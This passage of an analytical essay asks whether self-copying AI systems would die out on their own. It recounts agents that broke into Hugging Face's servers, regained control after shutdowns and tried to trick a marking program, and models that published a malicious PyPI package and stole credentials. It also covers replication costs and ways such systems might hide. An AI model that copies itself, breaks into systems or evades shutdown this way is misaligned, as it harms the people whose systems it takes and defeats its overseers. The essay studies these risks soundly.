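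The agents moved much faster than the people who might have stopped them. They reached the internet on 8 July and first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received the alert that led to its response on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet, and that alert was about their activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the break-in. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

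CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of it. In May, an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking for a file, and other agents found it and added their own. People then interrupted the activity several times, but it kept coming back.

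| Date | What people did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to the agents but let the test continue | Agents kept control of the shared server until their heavy use crashed it on 4 July |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a new server with no messages on it | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day |
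| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | On 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the shared server |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the research model and its relatives | OpenAI found one version that it had overlooked, and shut it down on 29 July |

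The activity returned after 6 July even though OpenAI had erased the messages. OpenAI notes that it had trained the agents involved while the earlier message board existed. It also found that training had rewarded some models for improvising ways to communicate. So the new agents didn't need to find old messages to start again, though leftover material did help on 19 July. Someone who had checked the server on 7 July and found no messages could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

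### Why most of the agents stopped on 12 July

One event in the middle of the attack looks a little like burnout. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, a day before the company locked out the remaining agents.

METR doesn't know why the agents stopped. It suspects that an outside process killed them, because agents from two batches that had started at different times all stopped together. OpenAI had also given each agent a limited computing budget for its task, but none had been discussing a moment when many of them would run out. An outside process seems the most likely explanation, but METR did not examine the ends of these agents' records to confirm it. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and there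 were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to use AI agents to read most of the material.

The loss of so many agents didn't end the attack. According to OpenAI, the remaining agents downloaded a large private file later on 12 July and altered a private Hugging Face code repository on 13 July. Some kept trying after Hugging Face had revoked their access. One mistook the resulting error for a sign of an overloaded service and planned to wait until it recovered.

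Lack of success may also have slowed the agents. METR thinks activity fell partly because they found little that helped them trick the marking program. One agent that had been coordinating much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face for this reason, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. This is probably the best evidence in the episode that the agents' own limits slowed their spread. But an agent that finds nothing useful at one company may turn to another.

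The budgets also limited each agent more than they limited the group. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Budgets alone would have ended the activity only if the researchers had stopped launching agents or new agents had stopped finding the messages.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

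OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another AI company, to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In each incident, Anthropic had told a model to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network and had said that there was no internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave the models internet access, and they broke into real organisations.

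In one of these tests, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

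The package reached 15 systems because they downloaded it from the registry. Mythos 5 did not copy itself. Anthropic says none of its models did so in any of these incidents, and its later assessment adds that each run involved a single instance working alone.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. This was control rather than burnout, because people had built those systems to catch malicious packages. The removal prevented further downloads but did not take away the credentials the model already had.

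The registry noticed the package within the hour, but Anthropic took much longer to learn what its model had done. It began its review on 23 July and found the three incidents the next day. It doesn't give the date of the Mythos 5 run, but the earliest of the three incidents was in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

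By then the runs in the four incidents had already ended, after roughly 10 to 34 hours each. A test run ends eventually whatever the model is doing, but a model that had obtained its own computers would have had no such limit.

One of Anthropic's internal research models did stop an attack on its own. It had broken into a real company's systems while treating them as part of an exercise, and it ended the attack after working out that they were real. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the most recent of the three. But when researchers later reran the test from points partway through, the model usually continued the attack. They concluded that its decision to stop may have been luck.

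Other models were less willing to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. In reruns of the Mythos 5 case, somewhat clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In Anthropic's simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models may be more likely to hold back, but whenever they did attack, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. They could behave better or worse on the real internet.

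Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by UK AISI in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### A worm that outlived its operators

The best records of programs that copy themselves from computer to computer come from ordinary computer worms. A worm is small and needs no model weights or powerful hardware, so it can run on almost any machine with the security flaw it exploits. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and infected several million machines at its peak. Security researchers soon took over the internet addresses it contacted for instructions, which let them count the infected machines, and its operators abandoned it.

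The Conficker worm declined very slowly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after researchers took over the internet addresses the worm contacted for instructions. It also found that national campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections did fall far below their peak, but people were installing updates, running antivirus software and replacing old computers throughout that time, so the fall doesn't show how infections would have changed if everyone had left the worm alone.

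Conficker couldn't change its methods once its operators had gone, while an AI system might find a new way in after someone closed the old one. But a large AI model needs far more computing power than a worm, so the owner of the computers is more likely to notice that somebody else is using them. We therefore can't predict from one worm how long a self-copying AI system would last, but Conficker shows that a self-copying program can persist for years without anyone directing it.

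### Has any AI system burned out?

None of these reports describes an AI system that copied itself, so none documents burnout in such a system. The closest case is the research model that called off its own attack. It fits the definition of burnout given above because it had extended its activity to computers it had no permission to use, then stopped without anyone intervening. But it was a single instance on its developer's computers, and it still had targets and the means to continue.

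In the other cases where we know what ended the activity, people or their security systems stopped it, and a suppressed outbreak is no evidence that it would have ended by itself. If METR's suspicion is right, this also applies to the sudden stop on 12 July. Some of Anthropic's runs may have ended only because the tests ended, which would not show that the models had a limit.

However, the lack of documented burnouts isn't strong evidence that they never happen. Suppose an AI system copied itself to two rented computers, ran out of money and shut down a week later. The company that owned the computers might see only a customer who had stopped paying. Researchers tend to learn about the cases that do damage, so they could easily miss the ones that die out early.

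Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem for its own models. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have missed a large episode that ended by itself, although a search for serious harm could still miss a small one. Nobody can run a search like this on open-weight models, because people run them on their own computers, where no developer keeps the transcripts.

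## Could anyone rely on self-spreading AI systems to burn out?

No one has documented a self-copying AI system burning out. Anyone who wanted to leave one alone would therefore have to name something likely to stop it, and show that its harm would fade once it stopped and that fighting it would not be worth the effort. The causes of decline in biological populations suggest what might stop an AI system, but this is mostly inference, because few researchers have compared the two in detail.

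### Who compares AI systems with invaders?

The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* has the comparison in quotation marks, but no expert makes it in the article. The article covers *Evolvable AI*, in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels ask what would happen if AI systems began to evolve by natural selection. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. TechRadar reports that they compare evolving AI to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics.

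*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers have a different kind of responsibility for their products than anyone has for evolution. She was objecting to the phrase "human-AI co-evolution", but the point applies here too. Developers train AI models and decide who can use them, so they are responsible for those models in a way that no ecologist is responsible for the zebra mussel. Comparing AI systems to invasive species may help predict what a system would do once it was loose, but it doesn't excuse developers from responsibility by making the spread a natural event.

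Invasive species also have a history of evolving to spread, which AI systems lack. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving to spread for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled which AI systems reproduce. The first AI system to get loose may therefore cope badly on its own. But its failure would be weak evidence about later ones, since starlings failed to establish themselves in New York before they succeeded, and developers release stronger models every few months.

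### What would stop a system that nobody was fighting?

The people who defend computers are the nearest thing a self-spreading AI system has to natural enemies. Blue crabs eat zebra mussels whether or not a manager wants them to, but a security team has to notice the AI system, work out how it got in and write a patch, which the owners of other computers then have to install. A decline that followed would be control rather than burnout. Routine updates are a borderline case, since an owner may close the security hole without having heard of the AI system. They would probably slow its spread, but years of routine updates did not eliminate the Conficker worm.

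Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to AI systems that reproduce in the wild. He notes that defenders catch up with a new virus long before it has infected every computer, and he expects a similar arms race that neither side wins for good. This is a fair reason to doubt that a self-spreading AI system would destroy civilisation, but it doesn't support leaving one alone, because people have fought computer viruses all along. Boudry expects experts to hunt down AI systems too, with the help of well-behaved ones, but thinks eradicating them would still be very hard.

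Running out of money is closer to real burnout. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install working copies of a model there. One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour per copy, a system with $10,000 could run one copy for about nine months, but a hundred copies would use up the money in less than three days. A system that multiplied faster than it earned would soon run out of money, but it could last much longer by running only one copy.

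A system that breaks into other people's computers doesn't have to pay for servers. Air and colleagues think its main difficulty would be finding servers with powerful enough processors that it could reach and break into, because few servers on the internet have such processors. But a copy doesn't use up a server the way earthworms use up leaf litter. Under the logistic equation, the number of copies would level off once the system had taken every server it could, and something else would have to make that number fall.

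Low diversity could also contribute to a decline. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they are even more alike than New Zealand's Argentine ants and share the same flaws. But a shared flaw ends a population only if something exploits it. A virus could reach the ants on its own, while a person would most likely have to find the AI system's flaw and decide to use it.

Self-spreading AI systems might also burn out because every copy makes the same mistake. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), two models that copied themselves in at least 80 per cent of tests never escaped a deployment that was about to shut down. Air and colleagues found that models were also limited by frequent refusals to follow instructions. One model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third stage of a chain of break-ins but in none of 114 runs at the second stage, so identical weights don't guarantee identical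 behaviour. A population can keep spreading even if only some of its copies continue, and anyone who has an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

### Would newer AI systems make it obsolete?

Quagga mussels often displace zebra mussels, and newer AI systems might likewise displace older ones. The question has been debated since at least 2024, when METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues, it treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, went further and claimed that shutting down servers would no longer work against a system that could reliably copy itself. That seems too strong, since a copy stops when its server does, although finding all the servers would be difficult.

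One reply to the LessWrong forum post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* calls the threat from self-spreading AI overrated unless the system is far more capable than people. To stay relevant, a rogue system would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models with far less computing power, and hide from the authorities as its spending grew. Rohlf (2024) complained that people who fear replication rarely consider its economics or the limits on similar autonomous systems.

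*The Next Ecology* replies that self-copying systems wouldn't need to build the best model, because they wouldn't be seeking commercial success. It adds that they might improve themselves in unfamiliar ways and share their designs. Nobody has seen a rogue system do this, but the point about commercial success doesn't depend on it.

Whether obsolescence would stop a system from spreading probably depends on how it gets its computing power. Suppose a copy costs $1.50 an hour to run and earns $2 an hour by writing software. If newer models push the price of that work down to $1, the copy loses money and eventually shuts down, even if nobody knows it exists. This is probably the best argument for burnout. But a copy that steals its computing power doesn't need to compete for customers. It only has to get past the defences of the most neglected servers, some of which may go years without an update.

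A newer self-spreading system could also take those servers from the older one. As with the mussels, counting only the older system would then show a collapse, even though the number of occupied servers had not fallen.

### How copying differs from breeding

When uncrowded, the crayfish in the invented lake double in number in about nine months. In the tests by Air and colleagues, an AI model took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the test, so we don't know whether the chain would have died out on its own.

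When this model didn't refuse, about a third of its attempts succeeded. If every copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded at that rate, one copy would become about 1,000 in a day. Waiting for the copies to die out could hardly work at that speed. A security team that could deal with 1,000 copies but needed a day to get started would have to notice the problem while there was only one copy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for eleven days before the company responded.

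Spread outside the experiment would probably be much slower, because the researchers had made their servers easy to break into, fitted them with suitable processors and told the model where to find them. A system that had to search for such servers might find one a week, or none.

Even slow spread would be hard to reverse, because one surviving copy can restart the population. A copy of the weights can sit on a forgotten disk without needing money or electricity, like a buried miconia seed, though unlike the seed it needs a person or program to start it. If the model is open-weight, people can download the file again.

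Low numbers might also mean that the system is hiding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control favors whichever AI systems are best at evading it, and Boudry agrees. Selection can't favor one exact copy over another, so this evolution would begin only once some copies had changed their weights, instructions or methods. But an AI system can vary its methods without evolving. In the tests by Air and colleagues, copies moved their files in several ways and set themselves up differently on each server, and much of what they did would look like routine work at a company that runs AI models. A survey that finds no copies may have missed them, as with the water fleas of Lake Mendota.

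### When a small group dies out and a large one grows

Some populations decline simply because they are too small. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect: animals that depend on one another's help die out below a certain number and multiply above it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents. In their model, the population's growth in each round of attempts, as a share of its size, is:

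κp(N) − μ

N is the number of agents and p(N) the chance that their joint attempt succeeds. κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost in each round. The chance of success rises with the size of the group:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β sets how much extra agents help. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.035. The population needs a 20 per cent success rate to hold steady, which it reaches at about 463 agents.

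For example, if κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a group of 100 agents shrinks by about 4 per cent a round, while a group of 1,000 grows by about 2 per cent. A developer who tested 100 agents would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would too.

In the model, a decline can also depend on defenders continuing their work. μ covers both agents that run out of budget and agents that defenders detect and shut down. Suppose defenders cause half of the losses in the example. If they stop because the population is shrinking, μ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the threshold drops from 463 agents to 16. The group of 100 then starts to grow by about 6 per cent a round.

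Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model. It leaves out any shortage of computers, so a large population grows without limit. It also treats the rate of loss as constant, although a bigger group might be easier to detect. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for real agents, or whether there is one. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

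### The break-even probability for a fast copier

A system that burned out could still leave lasting harm. Companies can change stolen passwords but can't recall private data the system has published, and programs it altered may keep running on other people's computers. In the break-even rule, these losses belong in B, the damage done before the bust.

Suppose a company discovers that an AI system has copied itself onto ten of its servers. The company can isolate them immediately for $2 million, including the cost of the interruption. If it waits and the system burns out, the damage is $0.5 million. If the system doesn't burn out, it spreads to other companies, and the damage and the late response together cost $200 million. The table applies the rule to this case and some variations. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

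| Situation | Acting now (A) | Damage before burnout (B) | Total if no burnout comes (K) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company isolates the ten servers | 2 | 0.5 | 200 | 99% |
| Isolation works only half the time | 4 | 0.5 | 200 | 98% |
| The company can watch for a day, then act | 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 93% |
| The system does much less damage | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 84% |
| Only a national internet shutdown would work | 150 | 0.5 | 200 | 25% |

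In the first four rows, the company would need to be at least 84 per cent sure of burnout, and no record of earlier cases could justify such confidence. In the third row, burnout would also have to come within the day. Even where burnout is nearly certain, waiting may save very little. A copy running on a rented computer will probably stop by itself if the prepaid balance runs out tonight, but a phone call to the hosting company this afternoon would probably stop it too.

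The answer is very different in the last row, because the response costs nearly as much as the damage it prevents. A delay can move a company or a government from the situation in the first row to the one in the last.

Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also oppose waiting but don't estimate any probabilities. They say that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, people must prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Taken literally, this could justify almost any response, however destructive. They also quote a more careful version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". That would cover isolating ten servers but probably not shutting down the internet.

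Boudry disagrees with them mainly about how close the danger is. He too thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI agents outright, and in *The Selfish Machine* he and Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. So even a prominent sceptic doesn't recommend leaving such systems alone.

### When the response does more harm than the system

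The argument that control is costly and can do harm is strongest when the response comes late. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND, considers how a government could respond to a rogue AI system that had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. The options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. According to a second-hand account, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic collateral damage.

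If that account is right, a government that reached this point might do better to hold back than to use the first two options, which could wreck hospitals and power grids and still miss some copies. This is a good reason to avoid those particular responses, just as the risk of spreading knotweed is a reason not to dig it up. It also makes an early response more valuable, because isolating a few servers does none of this damage.

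A government could also act against the wrong target. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. An official who mistook the agents for a foreign army's hackers might recommend retaliation, which could do far more harm than the agents had. Because the scenario was fictional, the exercise is evidence of what officials would want to know, but not of how fast such agents would spread.

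Smaller responses can be excessive too if they follow every false alarm. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real. A company that spent $2 million isolating servers after each alarm would spend $2 billion for every real case, ten times the damage in the example. If it first spent $5,000 on a reliable check of each alarm, and isolated servers only when the alarm was real, it would spend about $7 million for every real case. The checks would have to be quick, since a real system might be copying itself in the meantime.

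*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds, equivalent to a manager's triggers for action, that regulators could use to identify when an AI deployment has become able to evolve and needs controls. If a system can multiply a thousandfold in a day, a threshold based on the number of copies could easily trigger action too late. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would give more warning, because developers can test for them before release.

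Air and colleagues describe how two developers weakened thresholds like this. Anthropic's safety policy at first required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 it made replication a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication into a research category, so a model's ability to copy itself no longer delays its release.
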